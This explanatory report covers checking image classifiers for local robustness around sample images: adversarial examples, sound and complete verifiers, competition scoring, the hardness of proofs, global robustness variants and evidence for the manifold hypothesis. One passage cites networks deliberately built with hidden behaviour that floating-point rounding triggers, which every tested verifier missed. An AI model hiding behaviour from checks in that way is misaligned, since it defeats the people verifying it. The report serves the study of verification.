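# Checking Image Classifiers Around Sample Images in Place of Full Formal Verification

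## What is checked when an image classifier is checked around sample images?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Engineers would like to prove, before putting a classifier in a car, that it labels every picture of a stop sign correctly. Nobody can currently do this, because nobody can define mathematically which images are pictures of a stop sign. Researchers instead take sample images, mark out a small region around each one in the space of all possible images, and check whether the classifier gives the same label throughout that region. The samples come from a dataset or from a generative model, which is a network trained on images that turns a short list of random numbers into a new image. Some checks prove mathematically that the region contains no failure, while others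 only search for a failure and can miss one.

### Images as lists of numbers

MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, is the usual small example. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a computer holds it as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A classifier for these digits is a function on such lists. It takes 784 numbers and computes ten scores, one for each digit, and the label is the digit with the highest score. If $F_j(x)$ is the score that the network gives to digit $j$ on image $x$, then the classifier is

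$$f(x) = \arg\max_j F_j(x).$$

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which is the share of images kept out of training that it labels correctly. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) cites networks that score above 99.7% on this task and remarks that people commonly regard it as solved. This accuracy is measured at only 10,000 points in a space with 784 dimensions. It does not guarantee anything about the points in between, even those very close to the test images.

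In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his co-authors showed that accurate image classifiers can mislabel a picture after someone adds a small, carefully computed change, often too faint for a person to notice. They named the altered picture an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in robustness guarantees, credits Battista Biggio, who is one of its authors, and others with independently discovering the same weakness.

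*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a lesson in the Vehicle language for writing precise claims about neural networks, shows a typical case. A network labels a handwritten 0 with high confidence, but it labels as 5 a slightly altered copy that a person would still plainly read as a 0. According to Brau and colleagues, small changes that flip the label are easy to compute but seldom arise by chance, which helps explain how a network can have them all around its test images and still score above 99%.

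### The claim people would like to prove

A proof that ordinary software is correct starts from a definition of the right answer. Alan Turing was able to prove in 1949 that a small routine computes the factorial function because mathematics already defined the factorial. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts that proof and contrasts it with recognising cats, which has no mathematical definition.

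Fijalkow and Gupta describe an ideal classifier as one that gives the right label to every real-life image in every category, and still does so after any perturbation, meaning a change to the image's pixel values. To turn this into a specification (a precise statement of which inputs are covered and what the network must output on them), someone has to decide how to cover all real-life images, which altered images count as perturbations, and how to carry out the check. Checking around samples answers the last two questions and avoids the first by using a finite list of sample images in place of all real ones.

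Checking every possible list of 784 pixel values would not be a substitute for checking around sample images. Albarghouthi notes that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and researchers think that real images fill only a thin part of the space of combinations.

### One image and its epsilon-ball

To say that two images are close, one needs a measure of distance, which mathematicians call a norm. The usual choice here is the L-infinity norm, the largest change made to any single pixel:

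$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|.$$

The epsilon-ball around an image $x$ is the set of all images $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is at most a chosen number $\epsilon$. A classifier is locally robust at $x$ if it gives one label to the whole ball:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x'.$$

An adversarial example, in these terms, is an image $x'$ inside the ball around a correctly classified image $x$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$.

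In Albarghouthi's example, the sample image is a handwritten 7 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Each of the 784 pixels may change by up to 0.1, independently of the others. A grey pixel at 0.5 may end anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, while a black pixel can only rise, to at most 0.1, because values below 0 are not valid. Albarghouthi introduces the condition as a statement about brightness, and the ball does contain the 7 made evenly brighter by 0.1, but it also contains the 7 with any pattern of faint speckle that stays within the limit. It excludes some changes that look trivial to a person, such as turning a single black pixel in a corner white, which gives an image at distance 1.

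Geometrically, this "ball" is a cube with 784 dimensions. It has $2^{784}$ corners, a number with 237 digits, so checking them all is infeasible. Even checking every corner would not be enough, because an adversarial example may lie in the interior. The word "ball" comes from Euclidean distance, under which the region would be round. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) explains that the cube is practical because its flat sides can be described exactly by linear inequalities, which many checking methods use.

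For a digit classifier, the robustness question splits into nine, one for each incorrect digit. If the correct label is 7, each question is whether any image in the ball scores at least as high for the incorrect digit as for 7. The classifier is locally robust at the sample image if all nine answers are no. The output in Vehicle's tutorial shows nine queries for each MNIST image. The tutorial applies the same definition to a dataset by giving a separate verdict for each image.

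Local robustness has two slightly different definitions. Fijalkow and Gupta require the classifier to assign every image in the ball the sample's true category. Brau and colleagues, like the formula above, require only that every image receive the same label as the sample. The definitions give different results when the classifier mislabels the sample itself. A network that labels a 7 as a 1 throughout the ball is robust under the second definition but not the first. Brau and colleagues state explicitly that their kind of guarantee shows that a prediction is stable, and that the prediction may still be confidently wrong. For this reason, published scores usually count only sample images that the network classifies correctly.

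### Proof and search

Three activities go by similar names, and what a result means depends on which of them produced it.

| Activity | What it covers | If the network passes | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over all inputs | Every input that the specification allows | The property holds everywhere | At least one input breaks the property; it may be meaningless noise |
| Proof inside one ball | Every image in the epsilon-ball around one sample | The ball contains no adversarial example; images outside it remain open | An adversarial example exists in the ball |
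| Search inside one ball | Only the images that the search tries | The search found nothing; an adversarial example may still exist | The search has produced an adversarial example, so the network is not robust there |

The approach in the first row works well in some other fields. Albarghouthi describes a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders using a few inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. An expert can write a rule directly in those quantities, such as that the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1500 if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, much slower, and so on (in that system the lowest score wins). The rule covers a whole region of situations without any samples because each input has a meaning, whereas a single pixel of a photograph has no such meaning by itself.

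Requiring robustness around every possible image does not fix the problem with the first row either. If a 3 is gradually blended into an 8, the label has to change at some point. Images just before and just after that point can be arbitrarily close, so each lies in the other's ball. Any classifier that uses more than one label therefore fails the requirement, however good it is, so robustness has to be a claim about chosen images.

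People use "testing around samples" for both the second and third rows. This matters because a clean result is strong evidence when it comes from a proof and weak evidence when it comes from a search. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) warns against a related mistake, confusing testing with proof methods that cannot always reach a verdict. The rest of this report states whether each result comes from a search or a proof.

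### Attacks and verifiers

An attack, which some authors call falsification, is a search for an adversarial example. It need not involve a hostile person. Brau and colleagues use the word for brevity and because the smallest disturbance that breaks a system is far from typical noise, but they add that nothing in their treatment requires intent. A successful attack produces an image that anyone can run through the classifier to confirm the failure. If the attack fails, there is no comparable proof, since a stronger search might have succeeded. Brau and colleagues report that developers have repeatedly announced networks that withstood the known attacks, and that better attacks then defeated them.

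A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists in the ball. It takes the classifier, the sample image and $\epsilon$, and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown".

A verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier returns "proved". Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and is always right when it returns "violated". Verifiers commonly give up completeness to gain speed, but a proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound. Suppose that the score for 7 exceeds every other score by at least 0.2 everywhere in the ball. A fast method that computes only a rough lower limit on that lead might arrive at minus 0.3. This limit is correct, but it doesn't rule out another digit winning, so the verifier has to return "unknown" even though the network is robust there.

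Definitions of completeness vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that a method return "true" whenever the property is true. By that standard, an attack that declares the network robust whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because it will find none where none exists. It is also unsound, because it declares the network robust even when it has missed an adversarial example. The stricter definition of Liu and colleagues applies below.

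Completeness also assumes unlimited time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents a complete verifier but notes that, under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and answers only some questions. In practice, verifiers always run under time limits. In the annual verification competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers' example is an MNIST classifier with one input image and one value of $\epsilon$. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

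The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply the offending image, and the organisers run the network on it. Earlier editions allowed small numerical errors in the image's position, so an image slightly outside the ball could pass as a counterexample even though another verifier had correctly proved that the ball contained none. Since 2026 the image has to lie exactly within the specified region.

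Le and Cao (2026) show in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that a network's accuracy can be much higher than its proved robustness. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won the competition every year since 2021, on the first 100 test images, with five minutes for each. The networks averaged 99.468% accuracy, but at $\epsilon = 0.007$ the verifier proved local robustness for an average of 54.3 of the 100 images. An image may be missing from that count because the ball around it contains an adversarial example or because the verifier ran out of time.

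Even a sound proof covers only the network computed with exact arithmetic, unless the verifier also accounts for the computer that will run it. That computer rounds its numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which it adds them. In single precision, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with hidden behaviour that only particular rounding or ordering conditions trigger, and every verifier they tested missed it. They designed these networks to deceive, so the result does not show that ordinary classifiers go wrong in this way.

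## Why can't correctness be proved for every possible image?

There are three obstacles to proving that a classifier labels every image correctly. First, nobody has a specification to prove. Second, no classifier that uses more than one label is robust around every possible image. Third, the computation needed for proofs over large sets of inputs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The newest verifiers make progress on the second and third obstacles but not the first.

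### The missing specification

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, set up the problem with two functions. One function, $f$, models human perception: given an image, it returns the label that a person would choose. The other, $\hat f$, is the network, which training fits to $f$ using a finite number of labelled examples. The claim people would like to prove then takes one line:

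$$\hat f(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

The network's weights define $\hat f$ exactly, but only people's answers define $f$, so the only way to find the value of $f$ on a new picture is to ask someone. Huang and colleagues conclude that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense". Replacing $f$ with a second, better network would not help much. A verifier could compare the two networks, but somebody would still have to show that the second one labels every picture as a person would.

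One alternative is to drop $f$ and have the user specify a region around a given image $x$. The region contains only images that plainly belong to the same class as $x$, for instance every image within some distance. The user also chooses a family of manipulations that should not affect the label, such as scratches or a slightly different camera angle. The classifier is safe at $x$ if no manipulation inside the region changes its label. A program can check this condition because it depends only on the network, the image, the region and the manipulations. The user still has to judge how large the region may be.

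It can be wrong to assume that every image in the ball around a sample has the sample's label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon = 0.5$ around any image contains the uniform mid-grey image. The balls around a 3 and an 8 then overlap, so no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at both. At smaller radii, a few images in the ball may already look like a different digit, and the mathematics gives no way to detect this.

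Huang and colleagues check a region by dividing it into a finite grid of steps and searching the grid exhaustively, layer by layer through the network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who present a competing verifier in *Reluplex* (2017), object that a search that finds no errors is valid for the region only if the finite set of points represents the infinite region correctly. Huang and colleagues justify the grid by noting that digital images already come in discrete steps. Their guarantee also requires steps so small that comparing the labels at the two ends of each step reveals any change in between. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work showed that a known limit on how fast the network's output can change is enough to ensure this.

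### Counting the images

Suppose that people agreed to serve as the specification and label images one at a time. A digital file stores each MNIST pixel as one of 256 grey levels, so the number of possible pictures is

$$256^{784} = 2^{6272} \approx 10^{1888}.$$

A computer that had classified a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{36}$ of them.

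Almost all possible images are random noise, yet the digit classifier names a digit for every one of them. No digit would be the right answer for noise, so "correct" has no meaning for nearly all inputs, which is a worse problem than being hard to check. Adding an eleventh label for "not a digit" doesn't solve this, because a specification would then have to define exactly where a scrawl stops being a digit.

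Even the recognisable digits alone are too numerous to check one by one. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, which lets each pixel change by up to 25 grey levels in either direction, the ball around a single handwritten 7 contains at least $26^{784}$ images, or about $10^{1109}$. A verifier therefore has to analyse the ball as a whole.

### The label has to change somewhere

Nobody can state correctness for all images. Robustness around all images can be stated without $f$, but the blend of a 3 into an 8 has already ruled it out, and a short calculation shows how few images are needed to do so.

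Let $a$ be the picture of the 3 and $b$ the picture of the 8, so that the blends are

$$x_t = (1-t)\,a + t\,b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each pixel of $x_t$ lies between the matching pixels of $a$ and $b$, so every blend is a legal image. Suppose the classifier labels $a$ as 3 and $b$ as 8, and is locally robust at every image with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Among the eleven blends at $t = 0, 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 1$, neighbours differ by at most 0.1 in any pixel, so each lies in the other's ball and must have the same label. All eleven must therefore be labelled 3, including the last, which is $b$. This contradicts $b$'s label of 8, so at least one of the eleven images has a ball containing two labels. The same argument works for a smaller radius with more steps. At 0.007, the radius in Le and Cao's experiment, 143 steps are enough.

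The same argument applies to any connected set of images, not just to digits or straight lines. A set is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty parts such that every image has a ball around it, however small, containing nothing from the other part. Suppose a classifier uses at least two labels on a connected set and is robust, within that set, at every image, with a radius that may differ from image to image. The images with one of those labels form one part, and the rest form the other. Within the set, each image's ball contains only images with the same label, so it contains nothing from the other part. A connected set has no such split, so the classifier cannot be robust at every image in it.

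Even a network that agreed with human judgement on every image with a clear class would not be robust around every image, so correctness does not require such robustness.

The property still fails even without the noise. A writer can close the open side of a 3 a little at a time until it becomes an 8, and each stage is ordinary ink on paper. If real images form a connected set in this way, the argument applies to them too. It also applies if real images are defined as everything a generative model can produce, provided those outputs form one connected set.

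A classifier can be robust at every point of a set that has gaps, such as a finite list of sample images. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the L-infinity distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour and found that the closest pair is 0.33 apart. Balls of radius 0.1 around the test images therefore never touch, so a single classifier could be robust at all of the images.

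### What a proof costs

Most networks in this literature use ReLUs, units that return $\max(0, v)$. Each ReLU is in one of two states, either passing its input through unchanged or returning 0. If every ReLU stays in the same state throughout a region, the network is a linear function there, and standard methods quickly settle any question about it. A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and Katz and colleagues note that working through them one by one is practical only for very small networks.

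No method is likely to be fast in every case. It is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. This means the problem belongs to a large family of equally hard problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a well-known member of that family, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not $x$" is $1 - x$, and a clause with three terms becomes

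$$y = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr),$$

which a single ReLU can compute. It gives 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The final output adds up the clause values, so with $n$ clauses it equals $n$ exactly when the puzzle is solved. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

One step in the published proof needs a repair. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction must force each input to one end of that range. To do this, Katz and colleagues require $\max(0, s - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + s)$ to lie between 0 and $s$, for a small constant $s$. But $x = 0.5$ also meets this requirement, because the expression is then 0. Requiring $x - \max(0, 2x - 1) = 0$ instead allows only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and the theorem still holds.

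People check small balls instead of the whole input space because more ReLUs can switch state inside a larger region, so a proof can take much longer. Katz and colleagues measured this effect on a network with five inputs. At one test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at a radius of 0.1. NP-completeness does not explain the choice of small balls, because the result covers both cases. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen cite it as a reason why local robustness is hard to verify.

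### Networks whose inputs mean something

That network comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues checked the network for properties that include Albarghouthi's rule about a distant, slow intruder.

Seven quantities describe an encounter between two aircraft. The designers chose 45 combinations of values for two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and trained one network for each combination. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The networks replaced a two-gigabyte lookup table that already gave advice for each situation, which served as the reference for their advice.

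Katz and colleagues proved that 41 of the 45 networks follow the rule about the distant intruder, using about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also proved that none of the 42 networks to which a second rule applied ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. In another case they found an input for which a network contradicted the lookup table, and they planned to retrain that network. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faults in encounters that were not simulated.

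One result suggests that specifications can go wrong even when they describe physical quantities. On 35 networks, checking found violations of a rule that "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. An expert could settle the matter because the rule was about distances and speeds. If the counterexample were a patch of static, it would be hard to say whether the network or the rule was at fault.

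The ACAS Xu networks are also small. Huang and colleagues describe a digit classifier with 21,632 neurons in its first layer as small, and that layer alone has about 70 times as many neurons as an entire ACAS Xu network.

### Repairing the global property

Robustness around every image fails only where the label changes, so researchers have weakened the requirement there. These weaker properties are forms of global robustness: they cover the whole input space or a large box within it, not just the neighbourhoods of listed images.

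In 2021, Klas Leino and his co-authors proposed avoiding this contradiction by letting the classifier abstain. Any two images within $\epsilon$ of each other must then receive the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. The path from the 3 to the 8 now has to cross a strip of abstentions at least $\epsilon$ wide, so the label can change along it without violating the property. A classifier that abstains on everything also satisfies the property, so a proof is informative only if we also measure how often the classifier gives an answer on real images.

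Another repair uses the network's confidence. The scores $F_j(x)$ can be converted into positive numbers that add up to 1, with a standard formula that divides $e^{F_j(x)}$ by the sum of all such terms. The confidence is the largest of these numbers. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), by Athavale and others, requires a constant label only around images where the confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

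$$\|x - y\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{conf}(x) > \tau \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(y).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's label, as in the definition of local robustness. When two labels tie for first place, neither can have more than half of the total, so a threshold of at least 0.5 excludes the boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024) also study a global property of this kind in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*.

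Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that the 2024 condition is still too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, but changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The condition counts this as a failure, although a system that ignores answers below 80% would never act on the "cat". Their weaker, symmetric version requires two nearby images to have the same label only if the network is confident about both. For example, a classifier with a single input $x$ and the two scores $x$ and 0 reaches a confidence of 0.75 once $x$ is at least $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ away from 0. With $\tau = 0.75$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the symmetric property holds because confident inputs with opposite labels are at least about 2.2 apart. The original property fails because 1.1 and −0.4 have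 different labels and are only 1.5 apart.

Whether the weaker property is enough depends on what happens to unconfident answers. If a person reviews them, they do little harm, but if a car's software has to act on every frame, an attacker can still do damage by pushing the confidence below the threshold.

Katz and colleagues had already suggested leaving labels out of the property and limiting how far the scores can move. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, adopt a definition of this type. For all inputs $x$ and $y$ in a box,

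$$\|x - y\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |F_j(x) - F_j(y)| \le \delta.$$

Scores can change gradually, so the walk from the 3 to the 8 is no longer a problem. If the property holds for every score, a change within $\epsilon$ can lower the leading score by at most $\delta$ and raise any other by at most $\delta$. Any image on which the leader is ahead by more than $2\delta$ is therefore locally robust, and one run of the network is enough to check the lead. A classifier that abstains whenever the lead is $2\delta$ or less satisfies the abstention property.

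None of these repairs supplies the missing specification, since a network that labels every image "7" with full confidence satisfies all of them. When the box covers all of pixel space, they also apply as strictly to static as to digits, so a network can fail them because of two noise patterns that no camera would produce.

### How large a network the global verifiers can handle

A global proof compares the same network's outputs on two different inputs. The simplest method, which Katz and colleagues describe, places two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small region. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could complete such proofs only on small networks.

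Newer verifiers gain speed by tracking the difference between the two copies directly. Athavale and colleagues illustrate why with a network of two ReLUs. Both copies get the same input, so the true difference between their outputs is 0. If a verifier estimates each copy's range separately and then subtracts, its approximation of the ReLUs allows any difference from −1 to 1. Tracking the difference itself through the layers gives exactly 0.

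Their verifier, TwoSafe, works this way. It handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, up from 15 for the 2024 tool. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. The thresholds tried ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, except for the law-school network, where only 0.6 was tried. Properties are harder to prove at lower thresholds because the proof must cover more inputs.

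| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | $\epsilon$ | 2024 property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu, part of the input space | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

None of these is an image classifier, though the sensor network has nearly as many inputs as an MNIST classifier. Its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. The radius of 0.01 is also small. The sensor inputs run from −1 to 1, so it corresponds to 0.005 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, a little more than one grey level out of 256. At this radius and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample even to the symmetric property.

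Fukuda and colleagues test their verifier, SABRE, on image data. Their 817 problems come from ACAS Xu, MNIST and two small datasets, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs), and SABRE solves more of them than the verifiers they compare it with. When its estimate is too loose to decide a problem, SABRE picks one ReLU and splits the problem according to which copy of the network has the larger value going into it. If the first copy's input is larger by $d$, its output exceeds the second's by between 0 and $d$. This narrows the range that SABRE passes to the next layer, but SABRE remains incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove a property that holds.

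Verifiers for a single ball can handle much larger networks, with thousands of neurons according to Athavale and colleagues. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain that because global verifiers do not scale to these networks, designers check the balls around the images in a test set and treat the result as an estimate of global robustness, which helps them compare networks.

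## What is the evidence that real images fill only a thin part of pixel space?

Checking only the balls around sample images ignores nearly every possible combination of pixel values. Researchers defend this with the manifold hypothesis, the claim that real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Measurements support the claim, although they are rough. The hypothesis is a good reason to leave out images of pure noise, but a much weaker reason to let a few thousand samples represent all other real images.

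### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold of dimension $d$ is a set that looks like flat $d$-dimensional space when one zooms in on any of its points. The surface of a globe is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. For images, let $D$ be the number of pixel values (784 for MNIST), and let $P$ be the probability distribution from which real images come. The hypothesis is that $P$ puts all its probability on or close to a manifold

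$$\mathcal{M} \subset \mathbb{R}^D, \qquad \dim \mathcal{M} = d \ll D.$$

The intrinsic dimension $d$ is the number of independent ways a real image can change slightly and still be a real image. A handwritten 7 can lean more, grow thicker or move to the left, but most changes to its 784 pixels only add speckle. A surface with fewer dimensions than pixel space has no volume there, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness would take up no space in a room. Because a camera adds a little noise to every pixel, photographs lie close to such a surface rather than exactly on it, forming a thin layer around it.

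Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the hypothesis controversial and repeat two informal arguments for it from a standard textbook. The first is that small changes in contrast or brightness lead from any image to similar ones, and the second is that random pixels almost never form a picture. The second argument shows only that real images are rare. A tiny solid ball would also take up very little of pixel space but have all 784 dimensions, so evidence for a low dimension has to come from measurement.

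### Estimating the dimension from neighbours

On a $d$-dimensional surface, the number of data points within distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly like $r^d$. Doubling the distance gives 4 times as many neighbours if $d = 2$, and 1,024 times as many if $d = 10$. Most of an image's neighbours in a high-dimensional set are therefore almost equally far away, and researchers can estimate the dimension from the spread of these distances.

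To turn this into an estimate, let $T_j(x)$ be the Euclidean distance from image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour in the dataset, and suppose that the data are spread evenly near $x$. Any neighbour closer than the $k$-th lies within distance $t$ with probability $(t/T_k)^d$. It follows that $\log(T_k/T_j)$, averaged over the $k-1$ closer neighbours, is about $1/d$. Pope and colleagues average over all $n$ images as well and take the reciprocal:

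$$\hat d_k = \frac{n\,(k-1)}{\displaystyle\sum_{\text{images } x}\;\sum_{j<k}\bigl(\log T_k(x) - \log T_j(x)\bigr)}.$$

A typical closer neighbour lies at about 0.61 of the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in two dimensions, and at about 0.95 in twenty.

The table gives their estimates for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tried four values of $k$ because a small $k$ gives noisier estimates and a large $k$ tends to give estimates that are too high.

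| Dataset | Pixel values per image | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of these datasets, so Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures from a generative model that takes 128 numbers as input. If all but ten of those numbers stay fixed, the set of pictures can have at most ten dimensions, and for pictures of one dog breed the estimates were around ten. With more free numbers, the estimates were lower than the number left free. At $k = 10$, the method gave 27 for 32 free numbers and about 32 for both 64 and 128.

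The free numbers set only an upper limit, so the pictures may have had fewer than 128 dimensions. Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly that the estimates can be too low. Pope and colleagues added random noise in 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a dimension of at least 256, but the estimates were between 20 and 28. They had expected an underestimate, because the large differences between images can hide the noise and because 50,000 images are few for so many dimensions. The figures in the table are therefore better read as a count of the main kinds of variation, and a dataset could also have hundreds of fainter ones.

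The estimate also depends on the method. For CIFAR-10, three other methods gave estimates of 7, 11 and 96 free numbers, compared with 21 for the method above at $k = 5$. Pope and colleagues prefer their own figure because the other methods did badly on the generated pictures with ten free numbers. Even the highest estimate, 96, is about 3% of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

They also found indirect evidence in how classifiers learn. They generated pictures of two dog breeds by varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. The more free numbers they used, the more training pictures classifiers needed to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. This fits the idea that a task's difficulty depends much more on the number of ways images vary than on the number of pixels.

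### Separate pieces for separate classes

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, find this implausible, since handwritten 8s presumably vary in more ways than 1s do. They propose that real images lie on a union of separate connected pieces,

$$\mathcal{M}_1 \sqcup \mathcal{M}_2 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \mathcal{M}_L, \qquad \dim \mathcal{M}_\ell = d_\ell,$$

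where the dimensions $d_\ell$ may differ and each piece corresponds roughly to one class.

To test whether the pieces are separate, Brown and colleagues used a limitation of common generative models. These models apply a continuous function to random numbers from one connected region, and a continuous function cannot break a connected region apart. A model trained on 2s and 8s together must therefore also produce some images in between. They compared one model trained on a whole dataset with a set of models that each learned one class, using the same total computation. On MNIST, the single model had an FID of 19.1 and the per-class models 13.5, where FID is a statistical distance between generated and real images and lower is better. Models trained on random groups of images had an FID of 23.7, so the extra parameters of several models do not explain the gain.

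CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, but SVHN and CIFAR-100 did not. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, the random split scored better than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, the per-class models scored much worse than the single model, and Brown and colleagues attribute this to having too few images for each of the 100 classes. The test also cannot distinguish separate pieces from pieces joined by a few rare images, such as a 3 that is halfway to an 8.

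The evidence that classes differ in dimension is more consistent. Applying the neighbour method to each class separately gave widely varying estimates within every dataset except SVHN, and classes with higher estimates were harder to classify. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still cites these results as support for the union version.

If the classes lie on separate pieces, the blending argument no longer rules out a classifier that is robust at every real image, provided the radius is small compared with the gaps between them. A hundred samples per class would also cover classes on higher-dimensional pieces more thinly than the others.

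### Adversarial examples off the manifold

An adversarial example can lie on the surface of real images or off it. The difference matters for checking because a camera or a pen would hardly ever produce an image off the surface.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Once the letter and font are fixed, six numbers determine the image. They then attacked classifiers on 1,000 test images, using a 40-step search with five restarts inside the L-infinity ball of radius 0.3. For each adversarial example, they looked for the closest image that the same letter and font could produce. This was almost always the original test image, which means the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the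 manifold.

On real handwritten characters, where the manifold is unknown, they used a flat approximation built from 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result. Their explanation is that training drives the classifier's loss (its error score) close to zero on real images, so the loss is nearly constant along the manifold. An attack follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and that direction points away from the manifold.

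In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extend this to explain training. The decision boundary is the set of images where the label changes. They propose that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole surface of real images, then presses shallow dimples into it so that each training image ends up on the correct side. The boundary then lies just above or below every real image, so a short step off the surface changes the label. This would explain why adversarial changes are tiny and look like noise. As they predict, the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary fell quickly early in training and then stopped falling.

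To test the account on real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They measured how much of the change made by an ordinary attack ran along this learned surface. They also ran attacks that could move only along the surface or only at right angles to it. The last two columns of the table give the distances these restricted attacks needed, as a percentage of the distance for an unrestricted attack. All distances are Euclidean.

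| Dataset | Dimension of learned surface | Share of attack's length along surface | Same share for a random change | Distance needed off the surface | Distance needed along the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 27% | 14% | 103% | 364% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 18% | 20% | 101% | 623% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 18% | 15% | 102% | 570% |

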